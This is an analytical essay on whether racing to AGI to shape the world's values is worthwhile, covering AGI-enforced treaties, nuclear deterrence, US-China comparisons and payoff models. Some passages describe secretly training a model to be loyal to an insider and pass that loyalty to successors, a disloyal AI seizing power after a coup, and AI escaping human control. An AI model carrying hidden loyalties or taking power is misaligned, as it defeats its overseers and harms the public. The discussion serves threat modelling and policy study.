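AGI could make it harder to leave a treaty or cheat on it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree to make all their military and police AI systems and robots follow a treaty. Today, a president who wants more missiles than a treaty allows can order a factory to build them. Under MacAskill's proposal, the factory's robots would refuse. Each country would have to verify that the other's systems really were loyal to the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's parameters clearly. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly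 describes countries jointly designing AI systems that represent all their interests and giving those systems enough military power to enforce a compromise.

Both sides might want this, because neither could trust an ordinary promise and an arms race or war would be expensive. But inspectors would have to check every system that mattered. They could examine a million robots and still miss a secret factory, or one staffed by people. They would also need to examine the internals of a rival's military AI, and even then they couldn't determine with current methods whether it was loyal. Governments might also refuse to give up the right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

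If the countries solved these problems, an AGI-enforced treaty could last far longer than 30 years, although MacAskill says it wouldn't have to be permanent. But it would contain only terms both sides had accepted. A treaty between the United States and China might forbid attacks and limit weapons. It almost certainly wouldn't require China to hold elections, and the Chinese government might ask for a ban on foreign political messages as a condition of signing.

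### How deterrence protects regimes at home

Foreign armies have ended many regimes besides Hitler's. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when it fell to Spanish conquistadors and their local allies. A secure nuclear deterrent removes most of the danger of foreign conquest. If the United States can't invade China or disarm it, it can't impose its values there, but it also can't rescue people there from a government that uses AGI to make its rule permanent. So nuclear weapons block forcible lock-in across the world, but they may also protect lock-in within each country that has them.

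MacAskill's argument that values could last in a divided world relies on defence dominance, meaning that defenders have the advantage over attackers. In the past, this advantage was temporary. Castles and trenches worked well until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it when there was nothing important left to invent.

Nuclear deterrence is a more fragile barrier to conquest than real defence dominance, which prevents an attacker from taking the territory. Under deterrence, the attacker might take it, but the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities. That works only as long as leaders believe the threat and nobody launches by mistake. A dictator without nuclear weapons might also need a nuclear ally, which could make its own demands.

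One-party governments can last for decades even without AGI. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, and the Chinese Communist Party has ruled for 77 so far. Both are unusually long-lived, so a typical regime's yearly risk of losing power must be higher than theirs. AI that is loyal to the regime could bring that risk far below 1 percent by removing the danger of coups and revolts, but if the AI were disloyal, it could end the regime at once.

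A regime can also survive by giving up some of its values. China's Communist Party abandoned most central planning after 1978 and stayed in power. MacAskill cares more about whether values last than whether particular people or governments do, and by that standard some long-lived regimes have been less stable than they look.

Deterrence would protect a democracy's institutions too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good to protect an institution from all changes except those it approves of, such as changes that come from voting or moral reflection. A democracy could use AGI to defend elections against coups while leaving voters free to change almost everything else. It wouldn't have to be the first to build AGI, as long as its deterrent held until it had its own.

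### Richer and freer neighbours

Foreign countries can unsettle a regime without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they saw richer and happier societies. If he is right, a stalemate has an advantage over a world government, because people can still compare their country with others. A world in which some countries stayed free might gradually become freer.

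But Caplan's argument is about party members, whose loyalty mattered because they ran the country. If AI systems did their work, the regime might survive even if every official secretly envied the West. AGI could also make an authoritarian country so rich that its people would see freer societies abroad but not much richer ones. The freedom might still make some of them want change, but it's a weaker temptation than the one people in the Soviet Union faced.

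A regime can last for decades despite contact with a better-off neighbour. Most East Germans could watch West German television for decades before the Berlin Wall fell. North Korea has survived since 1948 next to a country that is now many times richer, partly by punishing people for watching South Korean programmes. AI could make such censorship much cheaper by checking every message and film instead of relying on informers. It could also help people get around the censors, but the government would have the advantage of owning most of the computers.

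Foreign technology may be harder to ignore than foreign ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Japan, which almost completely abandoned guns during its long isolation. It took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because its government feared conflict with better-armed foreigners. A regime that banned dangerous inventions today would face the same problem. Nuclear weapons would give it more time than Japan had, because an old missile can still destroy a modern city. But the regime would have to keep modernizing if its rivals found new ways to threaten its deterrent, and each new generation of military AI would be another chance for values to drift or for a system to turn out disloyal.

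### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that faces the same risk of losing power every year will eventually end. MacAskill calls one way a government might avoid this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years. They use those years to find ways to keep it for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. They never need a plan for the next million years, because they only have to make each period safer than the last.

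MacAskill doesn't put numbers on the risk, but a simple example shows how this could work. Suppose that the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in their first term and halve the risk in every term after that. The chance that they never lose it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81, or 81 percent.

If the risk stayed at 10 percent per term, they would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms and a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50. They would be certain to lose power eventually, but that could take a long time. If each term was twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, they would have an even chance of reaching the seventh term, which would begin after 630 years.

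The risk of losing power also has to fall fast enough. If it were 10 percent divided by the number of the term, so 10 percent in the first term, 5 in the second and 3.3 in the third, the leaders would still be certain to lose power eventually, although they would have a 47 percent chance of lasting a thousand terms. A government that starts out weak may also lose power before it becomes safer. If its risk were 50 percent in the first term and halved each term after that, its chance of keeping power forever would be only 29 percent.

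A government with nuclear-armed rivals could use the same method against coups and revolts, but it couldn't keep halving the risk of nuclear war by itself. If that risk stayed at 0.5 percent a year, and such a war would end the regime, the regime's half-life could never exceed about 138 years, even if it eliminated every domestic threat. Rivals might reduce the risk together through a treaty, perhaps one enforced by AGI, so a regime that wanted to last forever would have a strong reason to make peace.

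Escape velocity might also apply to rules. MacAskill suggests that the whole world could first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could then lead step by step to a more complete lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that many of the later steps may take little extra effort once the first are done. For example, if governments have already built a system for enforcing international agreements, making it last ten times as long might not take many more resources.

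### Worldwide values without a winner

While deterrence holds, a worldwide set of values would require the agreement of every nuclear power. The agreement would be most fragile at the start. If each of the world's nine nuclear powers had an independent 1 percent chance of abandoning it every year, there would be an almost 9 percent chance each year that at least one would leave, and full agreement would more likely than not end within eight years. The other powers might stay in after one left, or they might all leave together in a crisis. Without enforcement, shared values would probably last no longer than ordinary treaties, except where every country had its own reasons to keep them.

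A long stalemate also gives the world more time to settle into a permanent state. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 percent a year, this would more likely than not happen within 69 years. The stable state could be a permanent division of the world as easily as a single set of values.

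Settling space could make such a division permanent. MacAskill thinks star systems may be so much easier to defend than to conquer that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Countries might claim them on a "finders keepers" basis, buy them at auction or share them out under some agreed principle. Any of these methods would give a lasting advantage to whoever was strong, rich or well represented when settlement began. Settlement could begin soon after AGI, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if independent groups set off in different directions, they might become permanently unable to coordinate.

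Space could also end the stalemate by making one country far stronger than the rest. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids for material to make panels, which would power more mining. In one model, 99 percent of the mining happens in the last 4 of 31 years, so a small head start can become a huge advantage near the end. If a country spent $500 million to start and a rival noticed after four years, the rival would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also block the rival's sunlight by building closer to the Sun.

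These figures are speculative, and readers of the post raised good objections. One pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist. Another thought that countries able to build such machines would all start at once, because none would want to wait a year while its rivals grew. A third guessed that explosive growth on Earth would settle the contest before anyone had a swarm.

Deterrence would complicate the plan as well. A country with a thousand times its rival's energy would still have cities that missiles could reach, at least until it could shoot down all the missiles or most of what it cared about was elsewhere. The rival would have decades to notice and could threaten rocket launches long before the swarm became powerful. So a space race could end the stalemate, but a short lead in AGI wouldn't settle it.

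### Choices that are costly to reverse

A short lead could still have lasting effects if it let a country make choices that others later found expensive to undo. For example, a government might build its schools, courts and tax office around the first AGI. If switching to a rival's equally good system two years later would save $100 million a year but cost $2 billion, the savings would take 20 years to cover the cost, so the government might well stay with the first system. However, the rival could offer to pay for the switch, and AGI might make switching much cheaper by rewriting the government's software.

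The first AGI might also help design its successors, and so pass some of its values to systems people use decades later. Its builder couldn't be sure which values would survive, since developers can't yet predict what one model will pick up from another. If different companies' AGIs each designed their own successors, being first would matter less than keeping enough users to pay for the next generation.

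Early gains matter more if defence becomes much easier than attack, because whoever holds something at that point may be able to keep it. If the leader drew twenty undecided countries into its alliance during a six-month lead and defence then became dominant, they might still be its allies a century later. They could also leave peacefully, so the leader would have to keep them satisfied or deter them from leaving.

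MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have shaped the very long-term future. The liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have survived for more than two centuries in a modified but recognizable form. They could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and if AGI then enforces institutions based on them. But the founders took years to design and ratify their system, and Americans have since amended it 27 times. The first builder of AGI might have only a few months to make permanent choices, at the point when it knows least about how its AI systems will behave.

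## How much it matters whose values prevail

Even permanent influence over the world's AI would be worth racing for only if the winner's values were much better than the rival's. Many advocates of racing treat that difference as too obvious to defend. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks whether anyone has written a justification for preferring AGI under the US government to AGI under the Chinese Communist Party. The post started a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss their worries about AI.

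Part of the disagreement is about what China would win. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes between China overthrowing Western governments, gaining so much wealth and prestige that other countries copy its system, and making its own regime impossible to overthrow. He thinks most of the advocates he quotes fear the first, and he considers this fear unfounded because China is not aggressive. People in India or the Philippines might disagree, but China couldn't overthrow the American government while nuclear deterrence holds. It could also secure its own regime even if it built AGI second. The winner's values would therefore matter most in countries that copied it or depended on it.

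The choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China may also be less stark than it sounds. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that people rarely face that choice, and are more likely to affect whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. Most people in the debate still assume that one of the two countries will shape the whole future.

### The case against a Chinese-led future

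The Chinese government has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. It promised to preserve Hong Kong's freedoms until 2047, but imposed a national security law there in 2020 and then changed the electoral rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand for office. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. Drexel also worries about genetics. He thinks AI will influence which traits people choose for their children and that the Chinese government "harbors eugenic ambitions".

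The lack of a peaceful way to remove leaders may matter more than any particular policy. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, so the state took grain that people needed to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Tens of millions of people died. AGI could prevent that mistake by counting the grain correctly, but it wouldn't make a ruler admit being wrong. Every government is probably wrong about something important, so a system that can't correct its leaders becomes more dangerous the longer its values last.

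Commenters on LessWrong made a similar argument about safety. They expected the world to hear less about accidents and reckless decisions if AGI came from a country with state-controlled media, and cited China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. The United States has courts, a free press and non-profit organizations that might restrain an AI project. One commenter asked where the Chinese equivalents of METR were, and whether anyone had ever resigned from a Chinese AI company over safety. Another replied that a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, had found that even the risk of human extinction was discussed there, though the discussion was much less prominent than in the United States.

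People also argue that censorship teaches AI models to lie, which could make them harder to control later. There is little evidence for this so far. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, mentions a comparison of open-weight models in which the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5 percent. The only two American models, both from OpenAI, had rates of about 47 and 59 percent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if censorship taught models to lie, though it doesn't show that Chinese models are more honest in general.

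### Would AGI make repression unnecessary?

*Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives an optimistic reply to the concern about repression. It argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled vastly superhuman AI, so such a ruler would have no reason to build camps.

A government that could stop any violent uprising with drones might relax some of its repression, for example by letting people complain about it online. But fear of revolt can't explain everything the Chinese government forbids. A LessWrong commenter noted that Xi also bans entertainment he considers decadent and thinks hardship builds character. A ruler with such views might enforce them more strictly once resistance was hopeless. And even if people could say whatever they liked, they couldn't make the government act on it.

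Another reply is that China would share AGI's benefits more fairly. Someone in the same debate expected China to create "fully automated luxury communism" while American billionaires kept most of the gains. Xi has campaigned against inequality and corruption. But he also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and during recessions he has generally preferred investment in strategic industries to helping people buy more. American voters could respond to mass unemployment by electing a government that pays everyone an income. They would have a few elections to do so before the long-term future was settled, whereas Chinese citizens would have to hope their leaders changed their minds.

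### Who would stop a dangerous AI?

Nobody's political values will prevail if AI escapes human control. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with power might help prevent this, because the party would see a superhuman AI as a rival. The post takes the idea from an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics.

The post's evidence is that China already puts other goals ahead of speed. It turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States allowed their export, and it publicizes court rulings that protect workers AI might replace. The Communist Party also seems to plan to place officials in companies and government agencies to watch for AI that resists control. The American government, by contrast, might act only after a public outcry, which could come too late.

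This evidence is weaker than it looks. A government that turns down foreign chips to support its own chipmakers isn't necessarily worried about AI. The post also admits that officials in authoritarian countries may hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl. A Chinese engineer who noticed a dangerous model would have to report it privately to the party and hope someone listened, while an American engineer could also go to a newspaper. Still, the party would quite possibly be quicker to shut down an AI project once it understood the danger.

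According to a comment on *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, most people who want the United States to win hold that view because they think a future under Chinese control would be less valuable even if everyone survived, not because they think a US win would make an AI takeover less likely.

### Doubts about the United States

The June 2026 post also compares how the two governments use AI now. The author accuses the White House of using AI to help break international law and fight illegal wars, of trying to harm an American company that had legitimate safety concerns, and of being open to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The author also expects American AGI to strengthen an oligarchy, because the United States has been the world's largest economy for decades and has not shared that wealth widely. As a citizen of an American ally, the author would probably still prefer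 an American victory, but concludes that a Chinese one "wouldn't be much worse".

That conclusion goes too far. It relies heavily on American conduct abroad, and as one reader replied, authoritarianism is mostly about how a government treats its own people. A government that fights unjust wars but can lose elections is easier to correct than one that can't be voted out. But the point about foreign policy is fair from the perspective of third countries, whose citizens can't vote in American elections. The post's author argues that American foreign policy changes less between presidents than Americans tend to think.

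Drexel wants the United States to prevail, but he thinks American AI may already be doing more to weaken democracy than to strengthen it, through fake videos, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that promote extreme content.

Neither country's values are fixed. The United States allowed slavery for most of its first century, and many Black Americans in the South could not vote until 1965. China went from Maoism to a largely market economy within a generation. Taiwan shares much of China's culture, but it ended martial law in 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. So the objection to a Chinese-led future should be an objection to one-party rule, and someone comparing the two countries has to estimate how likely China is to abandon it and how likely the United States is to adopt it. The United States currently has a much better chance of staying free than China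 has of becoming free, but AGI could arrive when either country has a bad government and make that government permanent.

### What people elsewhere think

In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes two competing visions of AI, as a strategic asset to be restricted through export controls and alliances, or as a global public good. Xiao thinks China stands for the second, and mentions its offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. This may well appeal to a government that can't buy American chips. But Xiao judges an AI power by how it treats other countries and doesn't discuss censorship or surveillance inside China, and so hardly addresses the main objection to a Chinese-led future.

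Global opinion has recently moved towards China. In 2025, Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries about the leadership of major powers. Median approval of American leadership fell from 39 to 31 percent in a year, while approval of China's rose from 32 to 36 percent. Disapproval was 48 percent for the United States and 37 percent for China. In the Democracy Perception Index, a separate survey that rates countries from −100 to +100 percent, net perception of the United States fell from +22 to −16 percent in two years. China was at +7 and Russia at −11, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026).

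These surveys are poor evidence about which country would use AGI better. They don't cover AI, and opinions that change this much in two years are mostly about current leaders and events. Democracy Without Borders warns that people in countries with restricted media may be repeating what the state tells them when they rate their own democracy favourably. The same could be true of their opinions about foreign powers. But the surveys show that Americans can't assume the rest of the world wants them to win. A plan to spread values by attraction depends on what foreigners think, even if they are mistaken.

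### Whose values would American AI have?

"American values" could mean those of the public, the government, an AI company or one leader. Americans disagree about abortion, guns and immigration, so no AI could represent all of them on these issues. The government's values change after elections. AI companies write the principles their models follow, but nobody elected these companies, and a president may try to overrule them. In China, the public can't openly say what it wants, and the Communist Party's policies have changed greatly from one leader to the next.

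Some people hope that AI companies would be better than either government. A reader of the June 2026 post said they would take their chances with the heads of AI companies over the Communist Party. The author replied that the American government would take over the companies before they built superintelligence, just as it would if private companies were about to build the first nuclear bomb. The reader agreed. Another commenter made the more basic objection that an American AGI would put whoever held power at the time in charge, rather than democracy, and that people who reach the top of politics tend to want power more than most.

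Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how a few people could take over even an established democracy. In August 1991, hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow partly because soldiers would not attack the Russian parliament building. AI that replaced the soldiers would remove this obstacle, and the report describes three ways in which someone might exploit that:

- A head of state could order that military and government AI systems obey him personally rather than the law.
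- Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems that the army later used.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

To prevent this, they want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, to test models for secret loyalties, and to give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities.

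A race would make these precautions harder to take. A government afraid of losing will want to give AI to its army before anyone has finished checking it for hidden loyalties. It will also want secrecy, which limits how many people can notice a plot, and it may merge rival companies into one project. There will be little time for checks if the project's lead is small, and if the lead is large, nobody outside the project will have AI good enough to resist it.

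Racing could defeat its own purpose if it makes an American dictatorship more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a free American-led future is worth 100, and that a future under either the Chinese Communist Party or an American dictator is worth 40. If an American victory carries a 10 percent risk of dictatorship, it is worth 94 on average, or 54 more than a Chinese victory. If racing raises that risk to 40 percent, an American victory is worth 76 on average, or only 36 more. If the United States had a 60 percent chance of being first without racing, racing would have to raise that chance to 90 percent to produce an equally good outcome on average.

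An American dictator might also be worse than the Communist Party. Forethought's MacAskill thinks people who seize global power would be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* said that a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. To seize power, the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, and they couldn't easily use other people to control those systems, so a disloyal one could take power for itself.

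### If people converged on the same values

If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, even a dictator might eventually do what was good, provided he was willing to reflect and act on what he learned. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues against this view. They found that a surprising number of people who read drafts believed something like it.

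People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who think only pleasure matters may want a very different world from people who care about satisfying preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start in the same place and each pick a direction to walk. After ten metres they are bound to be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

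The spread of liberal values over the past few centuries may not be evidence of convergence, because it could have been an accident of which countries industrialized first. If China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic, and people would probably regard them as moral progress. Liberal values might also have spread because they suited economies that needed educated workers, and AGI would make those workers unnecessary.

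The essay also says that even if there are moral facts to converge on, they may seem so strange that people refuse to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. Advice from superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily lead people to agree, because they could choose advisers that shared their assumptions, as politicians do now.

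All this is fairly convincing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would converge closely enough to achieve most of the future's potential value. That is a much higher standard than choosing between two governments requires. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10 percent as good as it could be. Both an American-led and a Chinese-led future could therefore fall far short of the best possible one. The difference between them could still be enormous, but it might be smaller than the difference between either and a future in which people kept improving their values.

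### Trading between different values

People with different values can also make deals. Ord's *Moral Trade* compares this to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. Two people with different moral views can each do something the other cares about, and both will think the world is better for it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was roughly such a trade between rival powers. The Soviet Union wanted Western governments to accept Europe's post-war borders, and those governments wanted the Soviet Union to promise to respect human rights. The Soviet Union often broke that promise, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague used the text to put pressure on their governments.

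Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar world, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. AGI could help by enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other.

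Trade works best when people care about different things. Two groups that each want everyone to worship their own god have less to offer each other than they have to offer a group that mainly cares about nature. The United States and China could probably make deals about territory, trade or the treatment of prisoners more easily than about which of them should lead the world. Threats are another problem, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort money from someone who does. If people carry out even a few such threats, they could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Trade also needs at least two parties with something to offer, so a single ruler of the world would have little reason to bargain with anyone.

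### One centre of power or several

Someone who doesn't know which values are right may prefer several powers to survive. Suppose there are two powers, one with good values and one with worthless ones, and you have no idea which is which. If one takes everything, there is a 50 percent chance of getting all the possible value and a 50 percent chance of getting none. If each keeps half of the world's resources, the good one certainly survives. When value is proportional to resources, both cases yield half the possible value on average. But if half the resources are enough to achieve 90 percent of the value, the split is better, because letting one power take everything still yields only 50 percent on average.

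The answer depends on how confident someone is that the winner would be the good power. At 90 percent confidence, they would value a single winner at 0.9, the same as two survivors. If value were proportional to resources, they would much prefer a single winner. People may therefore disagree about whether one country should dominate because they differ in how sure they are of their own values and of who would control the winning country. If there is a real risk of a coup in that country, 90 percent is too confident.

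When there are several powers, people can also compare their country with others and argue about which is better. Forethought's MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on such open debate, which a global dictator could avoid.

The objection is that if several powers survive, several tyrannies could survive too, which might leave China's 1.4 billion people under one-party rule indefinitely. The calculation above gives a bad power a value of zero, but one that tortured its opponents would make the world worse. Several powers can also threaten one another or skip safety precautions to keep up. MacAskill leaves open whether a permanent balance of power would be good or bad overall.

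This objection would support racing only if the winner could free the people who would remain unfree in a divided world, and nuclear deterrence prevents that. The United States could still decide how widely to share power at home among courts, elected bodies and competing AI companies. Without such sharing, two people could end up making the decisions in a world with two surviving powers.

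## Whether shaping values and rules justifies racing

Racing could be worthwhile even if it brought only limited influence over values and rules, as long as that influence was worth more than the extra danger. Leaving aside any military or commercial reasons to race, it pays only if

*added chance of being first × share of influence gained × fraction of the future it lasts × value at stake > added risk of catastrophe*

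The added chance of being first is a country's chance of being first if it races minus its chance if it takes more care. The share of influence is how much of the world's values and rules the winner would shape, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The value at stake is how much better the future would be if the winner shaped all of it than if its rival did. It is measured on a scale where a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, such as human extinction, is a loss of 1.

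Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 60 to 80 percent, that the winner shapes the whole world forever, and that a future under the rival would be half as good. Then 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so racing pays if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But a country that can't defeat its nuclear-armed rivals won't shape the whole world forever. If it gains 30 percent of the possible influence and keeps it for a tenth of the future, racing may add only 0.3 points. All these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on some of them:

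| Added chance of being first | Share of influence | Fraction of the future | Value at stake | Most risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 points |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 points |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 points |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.9 points |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 7.6 points |

Whose values are better makes little difference here, even though people argue about it most. Someone who thinks life under the rival would be as worthless as extinction can set the value at stake to 1, but that only doubles the acceptable risk, from 0.3 to 0.6 points. How long the influence lasts matters much more, and near-permanent influence restores much of the case for racing.

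The right figure for duration, as a fraction of the future, depends on how far ahead someone looks. If a popular AI model has a 10 percent chance of losing its place each year, its influence lasts ten years on average, which is a tenth of a century but only a hundred-thousandth of a million years. For people who care mostly about the distant future, the figure therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that the influence becomes permanent. A 10 percent chance of permanence gives an average fraction of 0.1, however long the future is.

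The inequality slightly understates the case for racing, because a catastrophe can destroy only the future we would otherwise have had, and the rival might have controlled that future. In the first example, correcting for this raises the acceptable risk from 10 points to about 11, if there is no other danger. The inequality also assumes that the rival is more likely to win if we don't race, but the two countries might instead agree that neither will race.

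That difference affects how fear of defeat should influence the decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a model in which states consider defeat by a rival as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. It calls this assumption unrealistic, since states would probably rather lose to other humans than let AI destroy them. A milder defeat makes racing more tempting if the alternative is an agreement that both sides would keep, because losing the race would be less bad, but it makes racing less tempting if the alternative is letting the rival win, because there is less to prevent.

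### How much risk racing adds

Nobody knows how much racing would add to the risk of catastrophe, but researchers who model it generally use figures far above 0.3 points. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing none. They base this loosely on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even if the winner shaped the whole world forever, a 15-point risk would be too high unless racing raised a state's chance of being first by at least 30 points or the rival's future was less than half as good as its own.

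*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing to advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe (Gan also considers 25 percent). A shared limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, because safety researchers would have longer to work at each stage.

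The model is more useful for explaining why companies would go so fast. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Each also wants the prize for being first. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to this contest in the main scenario and 44 percent in the milder one. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result for states, finding that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause can be stable even if states fear a catastrophe less. So people who persuade governments that the winner will shape the world's values may make a catastrophe more likely, whether or not they are right about the prize.

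In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how racing could cause a catastrophe even if researchers solved alignment. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Rapid changes might overwhelm one institution after another, or people might gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control of their societies. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which more computing power can't speed up much.

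Racing would also weaken technical safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it for safety research, before the next one replaces it. Tests that show a model is dangerous are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. The usual reply is that faster progress also gives researchers better AI to study and to use in their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but better AI would arrive without a race too, and researchers would then have more time with it.

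### Payoffs for two rivals

Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of this kind and change them in steps. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, and only their order is supposed to matter:

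| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the full risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks make a race worse for both countries, but they don't change what either should do. Winning also might not bring a decisive advantage. A country's AI might dominate a rival's only if it were many generations ahead, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the project before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that without a decisive advantage, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but by their numbers it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

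The argument therefore depends on counting the benefits of cooperation. With those included, both countries do best when neither races, and each should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may be tempted to chase hares alone. A country that expects its rival to race would still do better by racing.

All four versions give a payoff of 0 to a country that holds back while its rival races, because the rival might then dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that this changes if AI doesn't provide a decisive advantage. A race needs a finish line, and AI development would have no obvious one, just as GDP growth has none. Losing would also be much less bad, since the winner couldn't dominate everyone else and the losers might catch up.

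Most of the argument about values assumes the situation this footnote describes. If nuclear deterrence raised the payoff for losing from 0 to 2, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, because a country would rather lose safely than join the race. Deterrence might also make a race less bad by removing some reasons for a preventive war. But it wouldn't stop AI from escaping human control, so the payoff when both countries race would probably stay low.

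A country that races to shape AI's values also can't easily tell when it has won. Gaining a decisive advantage would give it a reason to stop and be careful, but a government can always gain more influence over other countries' AI and rules, so it would have a reason to keep racing after it had built AGI.

### Is China racing?

The case for racing is strongest if the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain of this, but think such certainty is unrealistic. Racing gives a country's rival more to fear and may convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. The country could instead hold back and offer cooperation or threaten penalties, which would make its rival less likely to race.

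This matters even if the rival will probably race. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the rival races whatever we do. With the values in the last row of their table, holding back is then worth 1.5 on average (5 × 0.3) and racing is worth 1.6 (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7), so racing is slightly better. But if our racing raises that chance to 90 percent, racing is worth only 1.2 (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), and holding back is better.

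In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little sign of a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing the parameters of leading models. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They found none of the secrecy and tight control of technology seen in the nuclear arms race, and they think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least from what it says and does in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance.

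An American commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", but according to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz found that AI was one of the Chinese Communist Party's major priorities, but not clearly the top one, and that the party seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in building a general intelligence.

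Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which shows that a leading Chinese company is serious about it. Some American critics of a pause cite the plan as proof that China won't stop. But American companies have similar plans, and those don't show that the US government would refuse to negotiate. The lack of public evidence also can't rule out a secret Chinese government programme.

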